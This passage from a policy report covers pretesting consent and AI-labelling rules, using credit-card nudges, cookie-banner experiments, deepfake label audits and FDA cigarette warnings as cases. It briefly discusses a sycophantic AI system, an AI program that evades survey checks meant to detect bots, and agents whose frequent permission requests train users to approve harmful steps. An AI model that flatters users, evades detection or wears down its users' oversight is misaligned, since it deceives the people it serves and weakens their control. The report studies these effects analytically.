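Other attempts to change repayments with information did no better. Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Do nudges reduce borrowing and consumer confusion in the credit card market?*, tested messages on monthly statements and in separate letters and emails. The messages did not reduce long-run debt across two experiments with 183,441 cardholders.

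When the FCA published the results in 2018, it announced that it was considering a consultation on making lenders remove the minimum-payment prompt anyway. It planned to ask companies and others whether such a rule would have counteracting effects. There was some reason to pursue the idea, because most people pay by hand and the FCA's online experiments on manual payments had gone well. But the FCA never took the work forward, according to *Credit cards, financial difficulty and persistent debt* (2026) by the debt charity StepChange. StepChange thinks that inaction left the main cause of long-term card debt in place, and it now wants the FCA to raise the minimum payment.

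The FCA was probably right not to make a rule for the automatic-payment screen. A rule would have made every lender rebuild the screen, with no sign that customers would owe less. No lender would run the trial the FCA wanted in the time available, so it is still unknown whether removing the prompt from the manual screen would reduce debt.

The trial is a strong argument for testing rules before adopting them, but it also shows the need to measure the right outcome. A regulator of companion chatbots could easily repeat the mistake by counting how many users pick a "remind me to take a break" option when they set up an account. If those users dismiss the reminders or switch to another chatbot, the count will look like success even though their hours of use stay the same. Similarly, the labels on the sycophantic AI system changed people's opinion of it but had little effect on how much its advice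 influenced them.

### What people say and what they do

Regulators rarely have bank records and usually rely on survey answers. The FCA's research shows that those answers can mislead. Before a lender tested a box on credit card statements, the researchers showed a focus group a graph of how long it takes to repay a balance with minimum payments. The group called it "shocking". But when the lender added the box to real customers' statements in a trial with nearly 30,000 people, it had no effect on what they paid.

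Survey experiments did better in one respect. Adams and colleagues report that about 8,000 card users said online how much of an imaginary bill they would pay, and those who chose to pay in full tended to do so in real life. The researchers took this as a reason to be confident that hypothetical choices carry over. However, it shows only that people describe themselves accurately, not that a new screen would change real payments as much as it changed the imaginary ones. The automatic-payment trial suggests that people may make up the difference elsewhere.

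Behavior can also change when survey answers do not. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) describes an experiment in which 911 people saw social media posts with one of ten AI-label designs or no label. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had produced or edited the content, but did not significantly change whether they said they would like, comment on or share it. On TikTok, posts that disclosed AI use got 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts, according to Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, which summarizes research from the *Journal of Consumer Research*.

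These results may not conflict. If the 911 people were split evenly, each version had only about 83, too few to detect a 7% drop in likes. Disclosures in the TikTok comparison weren't assigned at random, so posts that disclosed AI may have been duller to begin with. But the *Journal of Consumer Research* team also ran eight preregistered experiments, which make it more plausible that disclosure itself reduced likes.

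A survey can also include a real choice. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image, and with or without a credit or label. They then measured demand for the outlet's newsletter and found little change on average. Many participants could not correctly recall where the picture had come from, so one explanation for the small effect is that they did not notice the label.

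Mitrevska and colleagues point out that most evidence on labels comes from asking people questions after they have looked at the material. Researchers can't tell from the answers whether a label changed what people saw or what they were willing to say. A participant who has just seen a conspicuous "Made with AI" mark can also guess what the study is about and answer accordingly. Mitrevska and colleagues instead recorded brain activity and eye movements while 30 people looked at faces. Labels made people look at a face more often but for less time at each look. These measurements don't depend on what participants want to report, but sitting in a laboratory wearing electrodes is even less like scrolling through a feed than filling in a questionnaire is.

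### How quickly label effects fade

*A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does* (Szczesna, 2026) describes a 2026 longitudinal study that found AI labels on social media had much less influence on sharing after eighteen days. Szczesna, who works on AI product design, does not name the study or give its sample size, so the finding is weak evidence on its own.

Better-documented cases make it plausible that effects fade over time. In the FCA's research, letters and emails led 1 to 2 in every 100 recipients to switch from automatic minimum payments to a fixed amount. The effect was similar at three lenders and shrank over the following months. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects the experience of people who run experiments at technology companies. Most of them consider novelty effects common, meaning that the response to a change often changes in size after the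 first few days. One company ignores the data from those days, while other experimenters doubted that novelty effects would often change a decision.

Effects can also grow over time. According to the same report, a change in how a social media feed ranks posts may take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users, so a two-week test would miss more than half of that effect. Similarly, an AI label might have little effect on people's trust in photographs in the first two weeks but a much larger one over a year, as they learn how often the pictures they see are artificial.

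A regulator therefore needs to know how an effect fades over time, and two measurements can't show that. The persuasive effect that fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 may have mostly disappeared within a week or declined steadily for months. Election ads matter for a few weeks, so the two patterns would lead to different decisions about a rule for them.

### Respondents who are not people

An online pretest also depends on its participants being human. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported that an AI program he had built to answer online surveys passed almost all the questions that researchers use to catch inattentive or automated respondents. Online panels pay people to complete surveys, which gives them a motive to use such programs.

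The bias these programs introduce depends on how they answer. Suppose, in the chatbot notice example, that one participant in twenty is a program that reads every word on the screen. Without the notice it answers that a person wrote the replies, and with the notice it answers that a computer program did. Even if the notice has no effect on humans, the experiment will show a rise of five percentage points in correct answers, the effect the regulator wanted. If the programs instead answer "a computer program" in every arm, they will hide part of a real effect. A larger sample corrects neither error, and attention checks increase both if they remove careless humans and keep the programs.

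Some researchers deliberately simulate participants by asking a language model to answer as many invented people would, which takes minutes and costs little. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) applies simulation to the design of behavioral experiments. One of its examples is a two-arm experiment in which respondents imagine a platform that labels AI content automatically. Half of them also learn that the system sometimes labels human content as AI and sometimes misses AI content. Everyone then rates the same four posts for accuracy and trustworthiness, and says how willing they would be to share them. Simulation could help a regulator find a confusing question or discard the worst of twenty wordings before paying human participants.

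Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's simulated answers predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The predictions were just as accurate for unpublished experiments, so the model was not just recalling results. Models have improved greatly since then.

But a high correlation only means that the model ranks treatments correctly, and its predicted effects could still all be twice too large. A regulator could reasonably use such a model to choose between wordings, but not to decide whether a notice reaches a five-point threshold. Even a model that predicted survey answers perfectly would share their weaknesses. In the credit card trial, the people who chose higher automatic payments later cut their manual ones because they had no money to spare, and a model simulating cardholders would have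 to predict that months in advance.

Models may also overestimate effects, as human forecasters do. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' results, and the median forecast was 4 points, compared with an actual average of 1.4. They suspect that forecasters relied on published studies without allowing for unsuccessful trials that were never published. Language models learn from the same published studies. The best check would be to have a model predict the results of field trials before they are run, and to compare its errors with those of people who run such trials professionally.

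### The chatbot notice in everyday use

The regulator in the earlier example needed about 1,560 people per arm to detect a rise in understanding from 50% to 55%. Suppose the panel experiment shows that five-point rise, but the effect in everyday use is only 1.4/8.7 as large. Understanding would then rise by about 0.8 percentage points (5 × 1.4 ÷ 8.7).

| Rise in understanding in everyday use | Extra people who understand, per million users | People needed per arm to detect it |
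|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50,000 | 1,560 |
| 2 points | 20,000 | 9,800 |
| 0.8 points | 8,000 | 60,600 |

The last row is an illustration rather than a forecast, because most of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 comes from selective publication, which would not affect a single preregistered test. Without selective publication, the ratio is roughly 3.6 to 1.4, and five points shrink to about two, as in the middle row. That estimate may still be too low or too high, because the remaining gap mostly reflects different kinds of nudges. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI notices.

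At $5 per person, three arms of 60,600 people would cost about $900,000. A bank with millions of chatbot users could run the comparison on its own customers for much less, but it would still have to persuade 180,000 of them to answer a question after the chat.

But the regulator may not need so many people. It decided in advance that a rise of less than five points would not justify the rule. If the true rise is 0.8 points, a field experiment with about 2,230 people per arm has an 80% chance of showing that the effect is less than five points. The regulator needs 60,600 people per arm only if it would adopt the rule for a rise as small as 0.8 points. Adopting it for so small a rise could be sensible if the notice costs companies almost nothing, since 8,000 more people in every million would know they were talking to a machine. But the regulator should set its threshold before seeing the panel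 result, or it will be tempted to lower it until the notice passes.

### Making a pretest more like real life

Testing at several companies shows whether an effect depends on the company. Suppose a chatbot notice raises understanding by five points on average, with a standard deviation of three points between companies. A trial at one company, however many users it has, measures only that company's effect, which could easily be anywhere from −1 to 11 points. The average from four companies would usually fall within about three points of the true average, and the average from nine within about two.

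Companies can refuse to take part in a trial or drop out of it. In the FCA's research, a second lender began the automatic-payment trial and saw similarly large changes in what people chose, but withdrew before the researchers could measure debt. If companies leave when they dislike the early results, the average result among those that remain will be misleading.

A more realistic feed makes people divide their attention as they normally would. Researchers can build a mock feed in which the labeled post is one of many, but *The paradox of AI content labeling*, which used imitation video feeds, acknowledges that they may lack the distractions of a real one. Researchers can also reach people on a real platform by buying ads. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes two field studies in which researchers paid to show a 30-second video about emotional manipulation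 to Twitter users who had shared misinformation, then examined what those users posted and shared. An ad can carry a warning, but it cannot put a label on somebody else's post. Open social networks may give researchers more freedom, and *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) is about widening the range of experiments they can run there. However, the people who use such networks are unlikely to resemble the general public, so a more realistic setting may come with a less representative sample.

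Testing the effects of repeated exposure requires a longer study, like the one in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). In the paper's short laboratory sessions, people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers worried that this reflected only what had just happened, so they ran a study with OpenAI in which people used an AI daily for a month, randomly assigned to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. A regulator could extend such a study by randomly choosing half of the participants in each group to see the three-hour reminder.

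People drop out of long studies, and some may leave because of the notice. If a reminder upsets one user in ten and those users leave, the remaining users will look unharmed. Researchers have to count how many people leave each group and try to contact them. Laws also last much longer than a month, so a month-long study may miss later effects.

Before a test begins, regulators can also record forecasts from officials, companies and researchers of the effect in the panel experiment and in everyday use. If the forecasts already agree closely, the test may not be worth running. If the regulator later measures the effect in everyday use, it learns whose forecasts to trust and how much smaller the effect is than in the panel. After doing this for a dozen notices, it could replace the ratio of 1.4 to 8.7 with one based on its own results.

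Some forecasters already do well. DellaVigna and Linos found that people who worked on nudges for a living gave a median forecast of 1.95 points, close to the actual 1.4. Expertise helped less with the credit card screen, which Guttman-Kenney and colleagues had expected to reduce debt. Nudge designers see the results of many similar letters and reminders, but regulators have hardly begun to collect comparable results for AI notices, so regulators' early forecasts will probably be poor.

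## What companies do with a consent or labeling rule once it applies

Once a rule applies, companies design the notice, and some of them earn more if people miss it or click past it. Researchers running a pretest design their own notice and want people to see it, so their results can be accurate for that notice and still be little help in predicting what the public will get. European cookie banners are a well-documented case.

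### What EU law required and what websites built

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Advertisers use many of them to follow people from site to site. Since a 2009 amendment, the EU's ePrivacy Directive has required websites to get consent before storing any cookie the service doesn't strictly need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set a higher standard for consent from May 2018. It must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people must give it through a clear action, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

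EU lawmakers described the kind of consent they wanted but left each website to design its own banner, so there was no standard version to test. Research on how a banner's design affects choices had also barely begun. By the middle of 2018, about 62% of popular European websites showed a consent notice, up from 46% in January.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) examined a random sample of 1,000 cookie consent notices. About 96% gave visitors no visible way to refuse. Of the 1,000, 28% only announced that the site used cookies, and 68% had only a button such as "OK". More than half steered people toward accepting, for example by highlighting the accept button or ticking boxes in advance.

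Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, checked 680 popular UK websites that used consent software from one of the five biggest suppliers. They set three minimum conditions based on EU law: visitors had to do something to consent, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and a third counted actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent. Where sites described the companies that might receive a visitor's data, the descriptions averaged about 8,000 words, or half an hour of reading.

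None of the 83 sites using Crownpeak's software met the conditions, compared with 26% of the 279 sites using Quantcast's. Nouwens and colleagues suggest that regulators focus on software suppliers, since correcting one supplier's software could improve many websites at once. The same approach might work for chatbot notices if many businesses buy their chat windows from a few software companies.

### How much the design changed people's choices

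Utz and colleagues randomly varied the consent banner shown to 82,890 visitors to a German website between November 2018 and March 2019. In the first of three experiments, 37% of visitors responded to a notice in the bottom-left corner, but only 3% responded to a bar across the top, the second most common position on websites. A regulator who tested a notice in one corner would learn little about how people respond to the same words in a bar across the top.

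In the second experiment, when visitors saw a list of purposes or companies with every box already ticked, about 30% of those on phones and 10% of those on computers accepted everything. When the boxes were empty, fewer than 0.1% did. Among visitors who saw the list of purposes and either accepted or refused all of them, 84% accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 0.2% when they were empty. Neither figure can be a good measure of what people wanted, and the typical visitor who answered such a list took only seven or eight seconds.

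Utz and colleagues compared their results with records covering about 2,000 websites from Cookiebot, a supplier of consent software. Acceptance on those sites was 99% with pre-ticked boxes and 6% with empty ones. The websites chose their own settings, so this comparison isn't an experiment, but it suggests that the effect wasn't limited to one German site.

Several research groups have measured the effect of moving a website's refusal button from the first screen to a second one. Three found a large drop in refusals.

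| Experiment | Refused with the button on the first screen | Refused with the button behind another click |
|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, 40 people in the US | 45% | 23% |
| Bielova and colleagues, 3,947 people in France (includes those who customized their choice) | 17% | 4% |
| Farronato and colleagues, 563 people in the US, on websites they were told to visit | 24% | about 6% |
| The same people in everyday browsing | 14% | about 5% |

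Nouwens and colleagues added consent banners to the pages their participants visited and found that hiding the refusal button raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. But they recruited participants through a university mailing list and one researcher's own contacts. An experiment with 228 people in Britain found no significant effect. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, wanted better evidence about the French public, so it worked with outside researchers, including the Behavioural Insights Team.

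*The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 experiment in which participants looked up product details on three invented shopping websites, without knowing that the study was about consent. On the first two sites, each person saw one of six banners, chosen at random. The control banner followed the CNIL's advice and had two identical buttons, "Accept all" and "Decline all"; 17% of people who saw it refused or customized their choice. Highlighting the accept button barely changed that rate (18%), but highlighting the decline button doubled it to 34%. Buttons reading "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked" raised it to 47%.

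Half of the people asked why they had accepted said they did so out of habit. That may explain why highlighting "accept" did not increase acceptance, since many people would have pressed it anyway.

The neutral banner posed a problem for the CNIL because, in a survey after the visits, 31% of participants said they weren't comfortable sharing their data in any way, nearly twice the share that had refused or customized on that banner. Bielova and colleagues note that the three banners that encouraged refusal came closer to what people said they preferred. But they compared group totals. A banner on which 34% refuse could match the survey even if many of those refusing don't mind sharing. A better test would compare each person's click with what that person said they wanted.

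### Banners in people's own browsers

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) came closest to real conditions. Participants installed a browser extension that showed a randomly chosen consent banner on the sites they visited and, where possible, passed their choice on to the site. They first visited 20 assigned websites, then browsed as usual for a week.

Hiding the refusal button cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites but by only 9.4 points in everyday browsing. The proportional drops were similar, at 74% and 67%, because people refused less often to begin with in everyday browsing. If that pattern holds for other notices, a regulator who wants to predict everyday effects from a panel experiment should apply the experiment's proportional change to the starting refusal rate measured in real use.

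The starting level differed partly because people closed the neutral banner without choosing more often in everyday browsing (22% of the time) than on the assigned sites (8%). Among participants, 52% believed that closing a banner meant refusing cookies, although most US websites treat it as acceptance. After allowing for these beliefs, Farronato and colleagues estimated that 30% intended to refuse in both settings.

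Changing the buttons' color or order had small effects, usually under four points. In both the French and American experiments, hiding a button had a large effect and emphasizing "accept" had little. The results differed for emphasizing refusal, which doubled the refusal rate in France but hardly changed it in the United States, where the researchers put "reject" first instead of highlighting it.

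These results could help a regulator decide which details of a screen to fix in law. For example, the regulator could require unticked boxes and a refusal button on the first screen, but let companies choose the colors. To find such details before adopting a rule, a regulator could add an arm to the pretest that shows the least helpful screen the draft allows. If a draft said only that users must be able to refuse, the French experiment implies that a company could comply and still get about three-quarters fewer refusals than a test of two equal buttons had predicted.

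### What regulators used, and where reform stands

The CNIL has fined several companies for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. In one decision, it objected that refusing took several clicks while accepting took one. It needed only to count clicks to make that argument, but the experiment later showed that the extra clicks had a large effect. French decisions now indicate that a banner must offer refusal on its first screen.

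Earlier experiments had little influence. Bielova and colleagues cite a comparison of 17 sets of official guidelines with 11 user studies, which found 11 gaps between them and only three points of agreement. The CNIL's experts explained that the studies often tested slightly different designs on people from other countries, and that a regulator can't base a legal document on results that could be challenged. An AI regulator should expect the same difficulty if it relies on academic experiments with labels it doesn't plan to require.

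Research on consent banners did not lead to a reform of the GDPR, according to the systematic review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). But the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly reflects this research by restricting dark patterns, which are designs that trick or mislead people into a choice.

Experiments on banners also raise the question of whether websites should ask for consent at all. Participants spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner during everyday browsing. At about 53 websites a week, that is six and a half minutes, or roughly $4 at the average US wage of $36 an hour. Farronato and colleagues used a model of people's preferences to compare possible rules. They estimated that banning manipulative designs while treating a closed banner as acceptance was worth $0.60 per user per week more than current US practice. Letting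 people choose once in their browser was worth $3.70 more than the best banner. Most of that gain is saved time, so it shrinks if people value those seconds at less than their wage. The model also leaves out the effects of one person's data on others. Still, 62% of American participants preferred a browser setting, and 62% of French participants said they would use one.

The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Websites would have had to respect a choice that the browser sent automatically. An earlier signal of this kind, Do Not Track, failed because websites could ignore it. But the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed this article on 18 June 2026. Dachwitz, in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026), attributes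 the decision to intensive lobbying and calls the article the only proposal in the package that wasn't mainly for the benefit of companies. In noyb's *Open Letter*, a coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics asked the EU to "kill the cookie banner". The coalition wants binding browser signals restored (Rijo, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, 2026).

The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Under its text, some cookies for measuring ads would need no consent, and a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). A website could still ask three times a year. If people who want to refuse had a one-in-ten chance of accepting each request, by giving in or clicking the wrong button, and the website stopped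 asking once they accepted, 27% (1 − 0.9³) would have accepted after a year and 47% after two.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council will follow, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### Consent to AI training and requests from AI agents

The same Council text would let AI companies train models on personal data, which may include what users type into a chatbot, on the basis of "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires no consent. Many companies already do this, but the practice is legally disputed. Critics call the change a blanket permission, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The GDPR lets people object to processing on that ground, so companies could use the data by default, and users who didn't want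 this would have to find out how to object.

The cookie experiments suggest that whether a choice starts switched on or off matters more than the wording around it. Suppose a chatbot with a million users shows each of them a switch that allows training on their chats. If they behaved like the German visitors on phones, about 300,000 would agree with the switch already on, and fewer than 1,000 with it off. The real gap might be smaller, because chats are more personal than cookies and users return to a chatbot many times. But unless it were far smaller, the 300,000 figure would not be evidence of what users want.

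A company must also decide what happens when someone closes the window. If 22% of the million users did so, and half of those believed they had refused, about 110,000 people would be mistaken about whether the company trains on their chats. A regulator could detect this by asking users a week later whether the company trains on their conversations and whether they want it to, then comparing the answers with each user's setting. Counting how many people agreed would not reveal these mistakes. Where the law does require a separate agreement, as China's rules on companion chatbots do for sensitive personal information, it is worth specifying the switch's default position.

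AI agents ask for consent far more often than websites do. An agent is a program that carries out tasks such as editing files or booking travel, and many agents ask the user before taking a risky step. Approving is the quickest way to finish the task, just as accepting cookies is the quickest way to reach a website. Bielova and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that one or two encounters with a dialog window can create a habit. In their experiment, a third website showed everyone the same neutral banner. Of the people who had just seen two banners without a refusal button, 10% refused or customized their choice, compared with 19% of those who had seen only neutral banners. An agent that asks about dozens of harmless steps may likewise get its user into the habit of approving requests, including harmful ones.

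Asking less often may lead users to read more of the requests, but it also lets the agent take some harmful steps without asking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the user reads one in five and always spots the harm in those. The user stops two of the ten on average. If the agent instead asks only about the 100 steps it rates as riskiest, which include nine of the harmful ones, a user who still reads one in five stops 1.8 on average. A user who reads three in five of the shorter list stops 5.4.

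So the benefit depends on whether people pay more attention when an agent interrupts them less. The cookie evidence gives some reason to doubt that they do. Farronato and colleagues showed some people a banner at most once every 10 minutes and others at most once every 60, and found no significant difference in their choices. People may respond differently when more is at stake, such as when an agent is about to delete a folder. Researchers can test this by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting how many users stop them, the method already suggested for human reviewers.

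### How many deepfakes carry a label

Companies can weaken a consent screen, but everyone still sees it, whereas a required label may never appear. *Drowning in AI Slop* measured how often labels were missing on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In late August 2026, its auditors collected 10,722 public posts by searching for topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and for a few terms about AI. Three auditors then examined a random sample of 500 posts by eye, using the European Commission's guidelines to decide which were deepfakes.

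The auditors found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts on sensitive topics, and 14 of these (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few deepfakes, the true share labeled could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The auditors counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. If platforms miss those too, the true share is lower. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

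The auditors measured coverage and did not try to show that anyone had broken the law. The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes falls on people and organizations that use AI professionally, so it exempts many ordinary users. Some of the posts were also up to three years old. The Digital Services Act names prominent labels as one way for the largest platforms to reduce serious risks but doesn't strictly require them.

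In September, the auditors also made 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, using ten popular AI tools, and uploaded them to the four platforms. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals of their AI origin, which a platform can check for automatically. Platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. A similar test earlier in 2026 had found lower rates:

| Platform | Uploads labeled, earlier test | Uploads labeled, September 2026 | AI labels visible on the post itself |
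|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% | 60% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% | 82% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% | 100% |
| X | not tested | 41% | 100% |

Automatic labeling seems to have improved between the two tests, but they used different tools and few files, so the exact gains are uncertain. Some failures looked avoidable. TikTok labeled none of the files made with OpenAI's tools, although they carried several kinds of signal, and X missed the image made with Meta's tools. Platforms also stripped most of the original signals from uploaded files, so if someone downloads a fake and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may have nothing to detect. On Instagram and YouTube, some labels appear only in the post's description, one or two taps away.

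Posts that used terms such as "aigenerated" were much more likely to have a label than posts on sensitive topics. Labels therefore tend to appear on posts that already disclose AI use, where viewers need them least.

Platforms' own reports can't replace such audits. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, counted about 153 million moderation decisions that platforms had reported to an EU database in the synthetic media category. About 130 million were removals and only about 1.4 million were labels. Sekwenz warns that platforms may apply many labels they don't report there, and that the figures don't measure how much synthetic media exists.

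### What reaches the public

A regulator estimating a label's effect on the public has to multiply the tested effect by the share of posts that carry the label. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels lowered belief in misleading AI images by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. If a third of such images have a label, the average drop across all of them is 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations. That puts the average viewer's belief at about the 47th percentile of people who saw no labels, compared with about the 40th in the experiment.

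In a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels raised the share of people who correctly judged a false claim with an AI image from 82.1% to 84.9%, or 28 more people in every 1,000.

| Coverage | Share of fakes with a label people can see | Extra correct judgments per 1,000 viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI image, as in the experiment | 100% | 28 |
| Deepfakes on sensitive topics in the audit | 33% | 9 |
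| The same, if only 60% of labels show on the post, as on Instagram | 20% | 5 |

These figures assume that labeled and unlabeled fakes are equally convincing and reach equally many people. They also leave out the implied authenticity effect, which makes unlabeled fakes more believable. If that effect is a fifth as large as the effect of the label itself, as in the experiment on German Instagram users, it cancels about 40% of the benefit when a third of the fakes have visible labels. It cancels about 80% when a fifth of them do, because there are then four unlabeled fakes for every labeled one.

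Low coverage also makes a rule harder to evaluate. Detecting nine extra correct judgments per 1,000 takes more than nine times as many participants as detecting 28. A regulator could allow for low coverage in the pretest by adding an arm in which only a third of the fakes carry a label. It could also try to raise coverage by requiring platforms to keep the origin signals in uploaded files or to show every label on the post itself. Or it could set performance standards that hold companies responsible for the result.

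Political ads have a similar gap. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in that year's US campaigns, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. Many of the undisclosed videos may have been lawful, since state laws vary in what they cover. Multiplying a disclaimer's effect in an experiment by the share of videos that carry one probably overstates what disclaimers achieve in politics, because campaigns decide which videos carry one, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave it off.

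## Is testing first worth the time it takes?

In June 2009, Congress ordered the FDA to add color pictures to new health warnings on every cigarette pack sold in the United States. The FDA has since run three large experiments on the pictures and text, and tobacco companies have repeatedly sued to block the warnings. No picture warning had taken effect by 18 August 2026, as Judge Don Willett (2026) noted in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, a ruling that kept the latest set on hold.

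The experiments caused little of the delay over those seventeen years, though critics of pretests could blame testing for it. The first set of pictures failed in court because the FDA had too little evidence for them.

### The pictures of 2011

Congress left FDA little to decide. It wrote nine cigarette warnings, such as "Cigarettes cause cancer", required them to fill the top half of the front and back of each pack and a fifth of each advertisement, and gave FDA two years to choose pictures to go with them.

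In November 2010, FDA published 36 candidate images for cigarette warnings. It also commissioned an online experiment with 18,000 people, described in the D.C. Circuit's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012). The control group saw the new wording in the old format, on the side of the pack. The others saw the wording with a picture and the number of a quitting hotline, 1-800-QUIT-NOW. Participants said whether they intended to quit or avoid smoking, answered questions about the risks, and reported whether the warning made them feel "depressed", "discouraged" or "afraid".

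The experiment could help FDA choose among the pictures, but it changed the picture, the format and the hotline number at once, so it could not show which change made a difference. Participants came from an internet panel and saw the warnings only once. FDA conceded that the study did not allow "firm" conclusions about long-term effects, and that it compared the candidate warnings with each other without measuring the effect of warnings in general.

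FDA chose nine picture warnings for cigarettes in June 2011, and five tobacco companies sued. In August 2012, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck the warnings down, two to one. FDA had written that it aimed to reduce the number of Americans who smoke, so the judges asked for evidence that the pictures would do that. Studies from Canada and Australia had found that picture warnings made smokers think about quitting, and one had found more attempts to quit, but none had shown that fewer people smoked as a result. The majority wrote that FDA had not provided "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would reduce the number of smokers.

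The FDA projected that smoking would fall by only 0.088%, which it could not distinguish from zero, according to law.co's summary of the ruling. Even if the forecast meant a drop of 0.088 percentage points from a smoking rate of 20%, an experiment would need about 3.2 million people per arm to detect it, so no pretest could have shown whether the forecast was right.

The government unsuccessfully petitioned the court to reconsider, objecting that the majority had demanded proof of reduced smoking and had ignored the government's interest in making sure people understand the risks (FDA, 2012).

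### What the free-speech tests require

American companies can challenge a mandatory warning because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make them speak. Courts apply one of three tests, and the test they choose largely determines how much evidence the government needs.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements. It lets the government require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. The intermediate test comes from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about commercial speech. The government must prove that its aim is substantial, that the rule directly and materially advances it, and that the rule goes no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny usually applies when the government compels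 people to express an opinion. It requires a compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule, and few laws survive it.

In 2012, the D.C. Circuit applied the intermediate test instead of the lenient one, partly because it thought the lenient test covered only rules against misleading advertising. It also found that the pictures were not purely factual. A picture of a crying woman, for example, did not show any health effect of smoking, and one of a man smoking through a hole in his throat might suggest that smoking commonly leads to such an operation. The full court dropped the first reason in 2014, in a case about meat labels, when it extended the lenient test to factual disclosures that serve other purposes.

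The same distinction matters for AI rules. An accurate "AI-generated" label states a fact, so a government defending it under the lenient test might need little experimental evidence. "Misleading" is a judgment about the content, so a court may want proof that the label works. New York's statement that a companion chatbot "is unable to feel human emotion" is harder to classify, because a company could argue that it is controversial.

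A pretest can help even under the lenient legal test by showing that a small notice is enough. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court objected to a disclosure that California required in up to 13 languages, because it could drown out the advertiser's own message. A regulator that had tested several sizes could tell a court that it chose the smallest one people noticed.

### From less smoking to better understanding

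In March 2013, the Attorney General told Congress that FDA would do new research and write another rule. Health groups sued over the delay in 2016, according to Public Citizen's *FDA Announces Long-Awaited Rule to Update Cigarette Warnings*. Daily Intake's *FDA Proposes New Graphic Warnings for Cigarettes* (2019) reports that three years later, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that FDA had "unlawfully withheld" or "unreasonably delayed" the rule. The judge gave FDA until March 2020 to finish it.

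The new rule had a different purpose. FDA's *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020) states that the warnings aim to promote greater public understanding of the harms of smoking. Congress had used nearly the same words in the 2009 act, which lets FDA adjust the warnings if the change would improve public understanding of the risks. An experiment lasting a few weeks can test whether warnings improve understanding, but it can hardly show whether they reduce smoking nationwide.

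The FDA held 16 focus groups and then ran an experiment with 2,505 people on 15 new written warnings. The control group read the nine warnings that Congress had written. Each of the other groups read eight of those and one new one. Ten of the new warnings did significantly better on whether the information was new to participants and whether they said they had learned something from it. Relatively few participants said that anything in Congress's warnings was new to them. Lawmakers had mostly chosen facts that people already knew, as they later did when they required notices for chatbot users.

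FDA therefore focused on lesser-known harms, such as cataracts, bladder cancer and type 2 diabetes (listed in FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements*). Its second experiment paired warnings with realistic pictures and tested 16 combinations on 9,760 people, including teenagers, smokers and nonsmokers. The control group saw one of the four text warnings that American packs have carried since the 1980s. Participants saw their warning in two sessions a day or two apart, then answered questions again about two weeks later.

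FDA announced beforehand that a new warning had to beat the old ones on both measures from the first experiment. Three of the 16 failed, and FDA eventually adopted 11.

| Outcome | Adopted warnings that did significantly better than the old ones |
|---|---|
| New information; learning; thinking about risks; attention; recall; three ratings of how informative, clear and helpful the warning was | 11 of 11 |
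| Gain in correct beliefs about the harm, a day or two later | 9 of 11 |
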